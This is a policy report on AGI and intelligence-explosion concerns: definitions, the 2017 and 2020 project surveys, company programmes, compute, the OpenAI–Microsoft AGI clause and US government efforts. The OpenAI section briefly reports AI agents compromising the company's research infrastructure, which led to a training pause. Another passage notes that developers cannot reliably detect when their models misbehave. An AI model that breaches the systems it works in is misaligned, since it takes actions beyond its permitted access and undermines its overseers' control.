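# Government and corporate programmes for artificial general intelligence, and the intelligence explosion as a policy concern

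## What AGI and an intelligence explosion are, and how AGI programmes have been counted

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Several large companies say they are trying to build it, and some governments fund research with the same aim. AGI might lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability as AI is used to improve AI. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for decades it interested mainly futurists and science-fiction writers. Government officials now consider it too, because AI systems have begun to do part of the work of AI research.

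### What the words mean

That definition of AGI is close to the one in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of expert opinion that describes AGI as the goal leading AI companies had set themselves. Many others are in use, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight. Language models drafted most of that report, which the policy research organisation RAND published, and the human researchers directed and checked it. One definition, close to the wording of OpenAI's charter, requires systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Another requires them to match the best human professionals in virtually every cognitive task. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead score models on ten domains of human cognition, such as reasoning and memory, and give GPT-4 27%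 and GPT-5 57%.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on how it is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both forecasts are now old, but the 69-year gap between them is still informative. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a podcaster in March 2026 that AGI had already arrived, and recent research papers held that it had not, the two sides may have differed over the definition rather than over what any actual machine could do. Kahn (2026) noted in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI,’* that the field has no universally accepted definition. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations also varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

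Sarma and colleagues also distinguish three moments that people often confuse: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when the developer and its customers use it widely; and when its effects show up in productivity, labour markets or the balance of power. So an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 and an engineer who expects AGI by 2030 can both be right. Anyone assessing a foreign laboratory needs to know about the first moment, which is also the hardest to see from outside.

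Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people, or than large organisations of people, at nearly all cognitive work. In the United States, an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", as *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explained that November. American official documents may therefore use the term for ordinary AI, such as a spam filter.

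Recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better successor, would drive an intelligence explosion. Weak versions of this process already exist. In February 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". Sarma and colleagues set their threshold of concern much higher, at AI that can do all or nearly all of AI research and development.

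The statistician I. J. Good set out the underlying argument in 1965. A machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever, could also design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that each round of design yields a big enough improvement, soon enough, to keep the next round going. Good treated this as beyond question, but most of the later dispute is about it. The abstract of his paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends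 on building such a machine early, so the paper was not chiefly a warning.

Singularity is an older name for the point at which such a rise makes the future unpredictable to people. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the term after using it at a NASA symposium. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, defined it as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". John von Neumann had used the word decades earlier about accelerating technology in general, but Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence essential. He thought it might come from AI, computer networks, people joined closely to computers, or biology. Vinge expected to be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away. Good's date, the end of the twentieth century, has passed. Vinge also held that governments could not stop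 the process even if all of them feared it, because a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. This claim about competition had little evidence behind it, and it remains one of the main things officials disagree about.

### What AI can do in December 2026

The strongest models now work as agents. Given a goal and a computer, they plan, write and run code, use other software and check the results, alone or in large teams. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A year ago the evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, then a new model, could complete about half of the tasks that take people nearly five hours. In mathematics, AI has progressed faster than many experts expected. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 panel in which a quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem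 by 2040. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, followed in November 2026. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. According to *Leading AI companies*, a regularly updated dataset from the research group Epoch AI, the value of the coding-agent work that OpenAI's own researchers commission was doubling roughly every month in October 2026. According to the same source, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are six to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking skill. Developers still cannot reliably make their models behave as intended, or detect every case in which they do not. Whether all this amounts to AGI depends on the definition, but the subject is not mere speculation.

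### Why the same official faces three questions

Governments have to judge who is building AGI, whether reports about a rival's effort are true, and whether to prepare now for a very fast rise in machine intelligence. Each answer affects the others, so these questions are hard to divide among separate offices for industry, intelligence and long-range planning.

A rival's six-month lead in AI would be a nuisance if progress is steady, but it might grow beyond recovery if progress feeds on itself. A report of such a lead would then justify far more drastic action, so the harm done by misjudging the rival depends on whether officials expect an intelligence explosion.

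Fear of a rival is also a reason to start or enlarge a programme at home. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) summarises an article in which Stuart Armstrong and colleagues modelled a race to AGI as a game. They found the danger greater when more teams compete, when each team strongly prefers its own AGI to anyone else's, and when the teams are closely matched, because skimping on safety then gives a larger advantage. If that is right, a false report of a near-equal competitor can do harm by helping to create the race it describes. How a government can prepare also depends on who is building AGI. It can regulate, inspect or buy from a company on its own soil, but has to rely on diplomacy, export controls and intelligence to deal with a foreign state programme.

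### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, has carried out two surveys of AGI projects. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 active projects with a presence in 30 countries. Most were academic or corporate, and most were in the United States. Three years later, Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 projects in 37 countries.

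The method was a wide trawl followed by hand coding. For the 2020 survey the researchers went through earlier technical surveys, the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* and the proceedings of the AGI conferences, searched the web, Google Scholar and LinkedIn, and followed up suggestions from readers. They also searched Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, and GitHub, where programmers share code. A project counted as active if it had shown any visible sign of life in the previous three years, even a blog post. The researchers then coded seven attributes:

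- the type of institution that housed the project;
- whether it published its source code;
- any military connection;
- its lead country and partner countries;
- the goals it stated for its AGI;
- how far it engaged with AGI safety;
- its size, in five classes from about five or fewer full-time staff to about 50 or more.

Comparing 45 with 72 overstates the growth in projects. Fitzgerald and colleagues applied their better search to 2017 as far as they could, which raised that year's count to 70. Of the 39 projects new to the second survey, 24 were already running in 2017, but Baum's search had missed them. The table uses the 2020 coding rules throughout.

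| | Found in the 2017 survey | Active in 2017, after the 2020 search | Active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries with a presence | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| At least partly in private corporations | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| At least partly academic | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| At least partly governmental | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| With identifiable military links | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| With openly available code | 25 | 32 | 33 |
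| Active on AGI safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| In the largest size class | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Between 2017 and 2020, AGI projects shifted modestly from universities to private companies, partly because academics who led projects retired or took other jobs.

Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government project anywhere. Only two projects were wholly inside a government, the China Brain Project and the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence, both under the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Both had worked with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences. Nine projects had military links, and most of these did basic research, typically with grants from American agencies such as DARPA and the Office of Naval Research. Five projects were based in China and 32 in the United States. Chinese institutions led or joined nine projects, and Americans took part in six of those, which Fitzgerald and colleagues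 read as a sign of cooperation more than competition.

Those numbers are less reassuring about military links than they seem. The researchers established that two projects had none, but could not determine whether the other 61 did. They worked only from published information, searched mainly in English, and excluded secret military programmes, so their totals are lower bounds. The undercount is probably worst in countries whose researchers publish in other languages, such as China. Six of the projects active in 2017 had no public presence that year, and were found only because they later launched websites that gave earlier starting dates. From this, Fitzgerald and colleagues inferred that about six more projects might be invisible in 2020. That is a fair guess for start-ups that keep quiet before a launch, but it is very little help in estimating the number of secret state programmes, which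 would not later launch websites.

### What a count of projects misses

A tally gives every project the same weight. Tencent's AI laboratory and He4o, a Chinese project on GitHub, each count as one. This was already awkward in 2020, when 53 of the 72 projects were in the two smallest size classes, with roughly 15 staff or fewer, and the largest project was more than a hundred times the size of the smallest. The four projects in the top class were DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-research projects in Lausanne.

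The size classes have since become much less useful, because a class that begins at 50 people groups the leading companies with middling start-ups. OpenAI listed 470 contributors when it announced GPT-5, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the top AI companies together employ on the order of 5,000 researchers. The surveys also didn't measure compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, which has become the resource that most clearly separates the leaders from other developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute of five American developers at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The median estimate for OpenAI is about 1.7 million, with a 90 percent range of 1.3 to 2.2 million. Google DeepMind's median is about 1.6 million, but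 its range is 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it may have been ahead. The medians for the others are 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. OpenAI's total had grown about seventeenfold in two years, and a survey every three years would have missed most of that growth.

Watching only the few companies that own most of the world's AI compute could miss some AGI programmes, because these companies rent much of it out. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced developers probably used less than half of the total. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, open-weight models and other work, and some of it could in principle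 serve an AGI effort that is not on any list of leading laboratories.

The surveys also excluded groups that worked only on deep learning, the technique behind today's leading models, unless they said outright that they wanted to build AGI. This was sensible enough, since the field was too big to survey project by project and would have far outnumbered the other projects. OpenAI and DeepMind were included because they named AGI as their goal. Google Brain, a deep-learning group that helped lay the foundations of current models, was left out because the researchers judged that it focused on narrow AI. Anthropic and xAI, SpaceXAI's predecessor, did not yet exist.

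Nobody seems to have surveyed AGI projects again since 2020. The closest equivalent is the company database that Epoch AI updated in November 2026, which has figures on revenue, funding, staff and compute for many of the main developers. It has far better data on resources than the old surveys, but it does not try to find every project, and those figures do not show which projects have military ties or who directs them. Epoch AI's estimates of compute use are also thinnest for the leading Chinese laboratories, where a Western official would most want them. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) acknowledges that the dataset covered only American developers at its launch in autumn 2026 and left the leading Chinese laboratories for later.

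### A test for an AGI programme

An AGI programme is an organised effort with staff, money and computing power whose stated or evident aim is AGI. An effort's aim and resources determine whether it qualifies, and who directs it determines whose programme it is. Its openness determines how confident an outsider can be about the other three.

An organisation's stated aim helps identify an AGI programme, but it needs to be checked against the organisation's work. Besides their 72 projects, Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded 39 others that advertised a focus on AGI but showed little or no work on it; some may have used the term to attract attention. An organisation can also work on AGI without using the term, so an aim evident from its work counts too. The meaning of a stated aim also depends on whose definition of AGI it relies on. The surveys' definition required only AI that can reason across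 a wide range of domains, a standard that ordinary commercial models of 2026 arguably meet already.

**Resources.** This criterion covers how many researchers, how much money and, above all, how much compute an effort has. There is no agreed minimum, but the leading laboratories are a useful comparison. Several of them had the equivalent of a million or more H100 chips at the end of 2025. A ministry's announcement with no budget or chips behind it is a statement of policy and should not be listed as a programme.

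Government funding is weak evidence that a government controls an AGI project. In 2020, the Chinese company Baidu and the Swiss Blue Brain project both received public funds, but neither was a government project. Better evidence is who sets the research goals, who can demand the results, and who could order the work to stop.

**Openness** is whether an organisation publishes its papers, code or model weights, or at least admits that the effort exists. Secrecy alone proves little, since the 2020 survey could find no code online for 34 of its 72 projects, and commercial caution explains many such cases. The least open programmes are covert ones, whose existence or scale a state deliberately hides from other states. Neither survey had a way to find them.

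## Company programmes outside China

Outside China, American companies run the largest AGI programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI, whereas Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX (through its AI division) also have other large businesses. All six have, or could quickly get, the staff and chips for a serious attempt to build AGI. They differ more in how they define AGI and in who could order the work to stop.

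### OpenAI

OpenAI states in its charter that its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". It released its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in November 2026.

OpenAI has published an unusually specific timetable. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was aiming for an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first target, defining an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company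 had set and defined the goal, then measured and judged its own results. The objection is fair, and OpenAI's own data support a modest reading of the result. A person had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

OpenAI has kept the March 2028 date but now attaches conditions to it. The automated researcher is to work under human supervision, and the company admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. It has promised to slow or stop work on any system that it cannot adequately safeguard. The date is a target for automating research at one company, not a forecast of AGI as the charter defines it, which would cover most paid work.

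OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). It then raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round*, 2026). In June it filed confidentially for a stock-market listing (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, 2026), but it has since put the listing off, probably until 2027 (Barmann, *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*, 2026). Its accounts therefore remain private, and outsiders rely on leaks, estimates and court cases. In one case, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at triple the 2025 figure.

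The non-profit OpenAI Foundation formally has the power to redirect all of this work, because it appoints the board of the public benefit corporation that builds the models. Directors of this type of company must weigh a public purpose as well as profit. In the only real test of non-profit control, the non-profit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but pressure from staff and investors restored him within five days. Management itself paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the company's latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

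### Anthropic

Anthropic's stated purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its leaders tend to avoid the term AGI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers "powerful AI", roughly a system that matches Nobel laureates in most fields. In March 2025 the company told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, a period that has now begun. The strongest model it sells to the general public is Claude Fable 5.2.

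Anthropic's finances are easier to check than OpenAI's, because it had to publish a prospectus before its listing in November 2026. Its revenue rose twelvefold to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and then reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). That is an annual rate of $46 billion, close to the almost $45 billion that the press had reported in May. The listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company was valued at $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026).

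Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, put Anthropic's 2025 loss at $42 billion. The company reportedly spent roughly $7 billion on rented compute that year, just over 40 percent of OpenAI's $16 billion. Much of the loss was therefore probably an accounting charge, so it is not a reliable measure of research spending.

Anthropic's compute has grown quickly. OpenAI, a competitor, estimated in an internal memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of Colossus 2, at up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI.

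Control of Anthropic is harder to establish. BestHub's *Anthropic Files Confidential IPO Prospectus, Targeting a Trillion‑Dollar Valuation* reports that, before the listing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed most of the board and Google held about 14 percent of the shares, with no voting rights. BestHub is a weak source, though the trust's role is well known. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, listed among the open questions whether the trust would keep its status after the listing and whether the founders would get shares with extra votes. The governance terms in the public prospectus are a better guide to who can now redirect Anthropic, because older descriptions may be out of date.

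### The programmes inside larger companies

Google DeepMind's mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". When it published its definition of AGI in 2025, it said only that AGI could arrive "within the coming years". Its current models belong to the Gemini 4 generation. Its parent, Alphabet, owned roughly five million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI guesses that slightly under half of this served DeepMind. Alphabet funds DeepMind and can overrule its head, Demis Hassabis. DeepMind's founders sought more independence from Alphabet for years but gave up in 2021. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, hold a majority of Alphabet's votes.

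Mark Zuckerberg describes Meta's aim as "personal superintelligence" for everyone. He said in 2024 that he had no one-sentence definition of general intelligence, and the company has set no comparable date for reaching it. Meta became known in AI for its open-weight Llama models, then hired heavily in 2025 for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Futurum's *AI Capex 2026* (2026) puts Meta's planned capital spending for the year at $115 billion to $135 billion, including a one-gigawatt data centre in Ohio and a site in Louisiana that could grow to five gigawatts. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can start, stop or redirect the programme almost alone.

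Microsoft was late to start building AGI itself because its agreement with OpenAI restricted it. New terms in October 2025 left it free to pursue AGI alone or with others (Microsoft, 2025). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, describes the aim as "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced AI that stays under human control and serves people. The scale of the effort is unclear, and even Epoch AI has no good estimate of the compute behind it. Microsoft has no dominant shareholder, so an ordinary board and chief executive make the decisions.

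Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models and says its mission is to "understand the universe", is now part of SpaceX. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk owned about half of SpaceX before it listed in June. In April 2024 Musk defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human and expected it within about two years. The Memphis data centres held about 550,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and SpaceX has been planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million. SpaceX has leased Colossus 1, which made up close to half of its compute at the time, to Anthropic. The lease is at least mild evidence that SpaceX is not sure it is close to AGI, because a company that was sure would be unlikely to lease that much compute to a rival.

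Several smaller laboratories aim directly at superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and its only planned product is a safe superintelligence. Reflection AI, founded by former DeepMind researchers, aims to build an open superintelligence. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) also discusses Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and Mistral AI in France. By late 2025 Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion, a small fraction of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Such laboratories would matter most if a new idea proved more important than scale. They are also easy to overlook, because a company with no product to sell has little reason to publish.

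### Whether anyone has reached AGI

The companies' definitions set very different standards. The right-hand column gives the answer that the evidence of December 2026 best supports.

| Source of the definition | What counts as AGI | Reached? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | No. Much paid work is physical, and agents still need steering on long tasks |
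| OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, as reported in 2024 | OpenAI systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | No sign of it. OpenAI spent far more than it earned in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" | Arguable. It depends on which humans |
| Microsoft's Suleyman, describing common usage | AI that can "match human performance at all tasks" | No |
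| Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, on "transformative AI" | AI that employers would hire, without knowing what it was, for half of all jobs weighted by pay | Probably not |
| Musk in 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human | In some fields, such as parts of mathematics, but not across the board |

Google DeepMind's definition is close to the one used here, and it leaves the most doubt about whether current models qualify. As Fletcher and Khan point out, a comparison with "humans" could mean the best person at each task, an average person or someone picked at random. The models of late 2026 arguably already meet the definition if the comparison is with an average person. They fall short of the best specialist in each field, although they come close in more fields every few months.

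Some people with a stake in whether AGI has arrived have already said that it has, or may have. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has suggested that a kind of AGI may have arrived, since Claude writes code about as well as the company's top engineers. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk claimed that GPT-4, released in 2023, was already a form of AGI. He had a legal reason to claim this, because Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI. Fletcher and Khan call the companies' definitions political instruments, and the same caution applies when a foreign state announces that it has built AGI. Before reacting, an official should find out which tasks the claim covers and which people the system is being compared with.

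### Contracts that depended on AGI

The best-known contract of this kind was between OpenAI and Microsoft. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft in return for money for compute. If OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would lapse. OpenAI could therefore gain a great deal by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft by disputing that declaration.

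The charter's definition of AGI was much too loose to settle a dispute over that much money. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the attempts to replace it. According to a December 2024 report, a 2023 agreement had tied AGI to OpenAI's ability to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI would continue sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI.

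OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the clause on 27 April 2026. They announced that Microsoft would remain OpenAI's primary cloud partner, with OpenAI's products normally appearing first on Azure (OpenAI, 2026). The Decoder explained that Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and that OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of how its technology develops, while Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share.

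An AGI declaration by OpenAI would thus no longer end Microsoft's licence or those payments, which makes such a declaration a little more credible. Contracts can still reward such claims, however. According to Bloomberg, $35 billion of the $50 billion that Amazon promised OpenAI in 2026 depends on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone.

### Spending and data centres in 2026

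Published totals for AI investment in 2026 range from about $600 billion to $1 trillion, mainly because they count different things. In February, Axios (2026) reported that the largest data-centre owners would spend $610 billion at the midpoint of their own guidance, about three times as much as two years earlier. Goldman Sachs cites a common forecast of $794 billion for the big American companies, which includes some spending unrelated to AI and excludes private companies and firms in Asia and elsewhere. Adjusting for this, Goldman Sachs estimates $1 trillion of AI-related investment worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States. Epoch AI also expected an annual rate approaching $1 trillion, almost 1 percent of world output. Neither estimate measures spending on AGI, since much of the world's AI compute is used for other purposes.

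Electrical capacity is a better guide to individual programmes. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. Forecasts cited by Epoch AI put OpenAI and Anthropic at five to six gigawatts each by the end of 2026. According to the trade editor Carroll, OpenAI is aiming for 30 gigawatts by 2030. That would require growth of about 74 percent a year from the end of 2025, well below the tripling in both 2024 and 2025, but the capacity added each year would cost far more.

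Some of this construction may be delayed. In February Futurum noted that Microsoft had $80 billion of cloud orders it could not fill for lack of power. Capital spending already takes most of the operating profit of the companies leading the construction, and Epoch AI doubts that the leading laboratories can keep increasing their compute so fast unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Company plans for 2030 are therefore weak evidence of the capacity they will have by then, though half-built data centres are fairly good evidence of their capacity next year.

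### What outsiders cannot see

A public model shows only the minimum that its developer can do. Laboratories use their best systems internally before release, and may never release some of them. The October 2025 contract between OpenAI and Microsoft had a category for models "intended for internal deployment or research only". Outsiders find it equally hard to observe how heavily a company uses such models. OpenAI has disclosed that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was running about three agent-workdays for each day of human work, but the company chose which measurements to publish.

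How a company divides its compute matters just as much, and changes in that division can be almost invisible from outside. In August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted where staff could run it. The share of chips doing reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. Use by other models rose by 17 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class work had been using roughly a quarter of the chips compared. An outsider monitoring only the total would have seen hardly any change, even though the company had sharply cut back work on its most capable model. A shift towards a secret or more dangerous project would be just as hard to spot.

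The share of computing power that goes to AGI is even harder to measure at companies with other businesses. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, but that half includes outside customers and some use of DeepMind's own models. Meta also uses its chips to select what people see on Instagram. A government would need the companies' internal records to work out AGI's share, because satellite images and sales figures cannot separate these uses.

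### Whether talk of AGI is fundraising

Many critics regard AGI as a story that companies tell investors. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) makes a careful version of this objection in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. Ordinary hype usually ends when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" attracts money and attention for much longer because it promises something too large and distant for anyone to check. People can judge a narrowly defined product such as insulin a failure, whereas a company can reword a vague promise and try again. The paper argues that venture capital thrives on such promises, and that the sense that an opportunity will soon pass makes regulation look like an obstacle.

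Parts of the record fit this account well. OpenAI and Microsoft used several tests for AGI over seven years, one of which was simply an amount of profit. Musk's two years have passed, and SpaceX raised $75 billion shortly afterwards. The huge spending is also weaker evidence than it seems, because investors may be paying for a very profitable coding assistant rather than AGI. Some of the money also returns to investors. Nvidia, for example, put $30 billion into OpenAI, which runs largely on Nvidia's chips.

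Customers were paying Anthropic $11.5 billion a quarter for what its models could already do, and a distant promise would not have earned that. OpenAI's targets for automated research have dates and at least rough definitions, so outsiders can tell if the company misses them. Belsunces Gonçalves wrote in 2025 that AGI lacked both a clear definition and technical feasibility. It still lacks a clear definition, but the doubt about feasibility looks weaker now that, by OpenAI's measurements, agents can carry out some research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

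Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe.

A company can exaggerate how close it is to AGI and still be trying very hard to build it. The hype objection is therefore a good reason to discount a chief executive's predicted date for AGI, but it gives little reason to doubt that the programmes are real.

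### The companies against the four-part test

| Company | Aim | Resources at the end of 2025 | Who directs the work | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI, explicitly | 1.9 gigawatts | Management, under a board that a non-profit appoints | Private accounts; some internal data published; best models closed |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI", close to AGI | About 1.4 gigawatts | Management and board; the trust's present role needs checking | Public accounts since 2026; models closed |
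| Google DeepMind | AGI, explicitly | Perhaps slightly under half of Alphabet's five million H100 equivalents | Alphabet | Much research published; best models closed |
| Meta | Superintelligence | Perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million H100 equivalents | Zuckerberg | History of open weights; division of compute undisclosed |
| Microsoft | "Humanist superintelligence" | Unknown for its own models | Board and chief executive | Public accounts, but little on the scale of this work |
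| SpaceX | Broad, but Musk speaks of AGI | 600,000 to 700,000 H100 equivalents | Musk | Some older models released; division of compute partly known |

Five of the six clearly qualify as AGI programmes. Microsoft probably does too, judging by its stated aim and its wealth, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that wealth goes to the programme. Of the smaller laboratories, Safe Superintelligence has the clearest aim and the least visible work, so whether it belongs on the list depends on its resources. None of these is a government programme. Voluntary commitments to the White House aside, only company managers, directors and, at Meta and SpaceX, a dominant shareholder could ordinarily stop the work.

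## What the United States government runs, and the proposal for a national AGI project

The American government has no publicly known programme to build AGI. It funds scientific research that uses AI, buys models from the companies that make them, and since September 2026 has asked those companies to accept outside audits. Some of this work has names that make it sound much more ambitious than it is. A congressional commission proposed a programme to build AGI in 2024, but it remains a proposal.

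### The Genesis Mission

The nearest thing to a national AI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump set up by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but its aim is the more modest one of speeding up science with AI. The Energy Department runs the Mission, under the general leadership of the president's science adviser. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to seek to demonstrate a first working version of a shared platform. The platform is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI agents that test hypotheses, and models trained for particular sciences.

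AGI is not among the order's stated aims, but the phrase "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization" is broad enough to cover work on general models, and the platform has to support large-scale training. The Mission could therefore supply part of what a later AGI programme would need, though its projects so far have other aims. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 278 projects chosen in July 2026, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19. The largest, at $60 million over three years, applies AI to the design, licensing and running of nuclear reactors. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) brought the total to 297 in October and added $159 million for 12 larger projects, including ones to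 simulate a fusion device, design enzymes and help run particle accelerators.

More than 15 federal agencies have together pledged over $5 billion to the Mission, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. The 278 projects came out of a much smaller call for applications, worth $293 million, and the department warned that selecting a project did not commit it to funding that project. Even the full $5 billion is only a tenth of what OpenAI's president said the company would spend on compute in 2026. The research teams will use AI models supplied by industry partners, so the Mission is more a customer of the leading laboratories than a competitor.

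### Defence and intelligence purchases

The armed forces and intelligence agencies are customers too. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, mainly to develop AI agents for national security work. Together the contracts are worth at most $800 million, less than 2 percent of what OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026. That is enough to buy adapted versions of existing models, but not to fund a leading laboratory.

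In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI for national security. It directs agencies to "adapt the best commercial and open-source technologies for mission use", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A government with a stronger model of its own would have less need to do this, so the directive is mild evidence against a secret American AGI programme. The evidence is weak because a covert programme could run alongside ordinary purchasing, and most officials would not know about it.

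An executive order of the same month encourages developers to let the government and some operators of critical infrastructure use new models 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In the order's policy statement, published in the Federal Register (2026), the government promises to work "collaboratively with the private sector". Officials can use early access to learn about models that a company is about to sell, but they learn much less about the models it keeps for its own researchers, which would matter most in an intelligence explosion.

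### What "Super Intelligence" means in official documents

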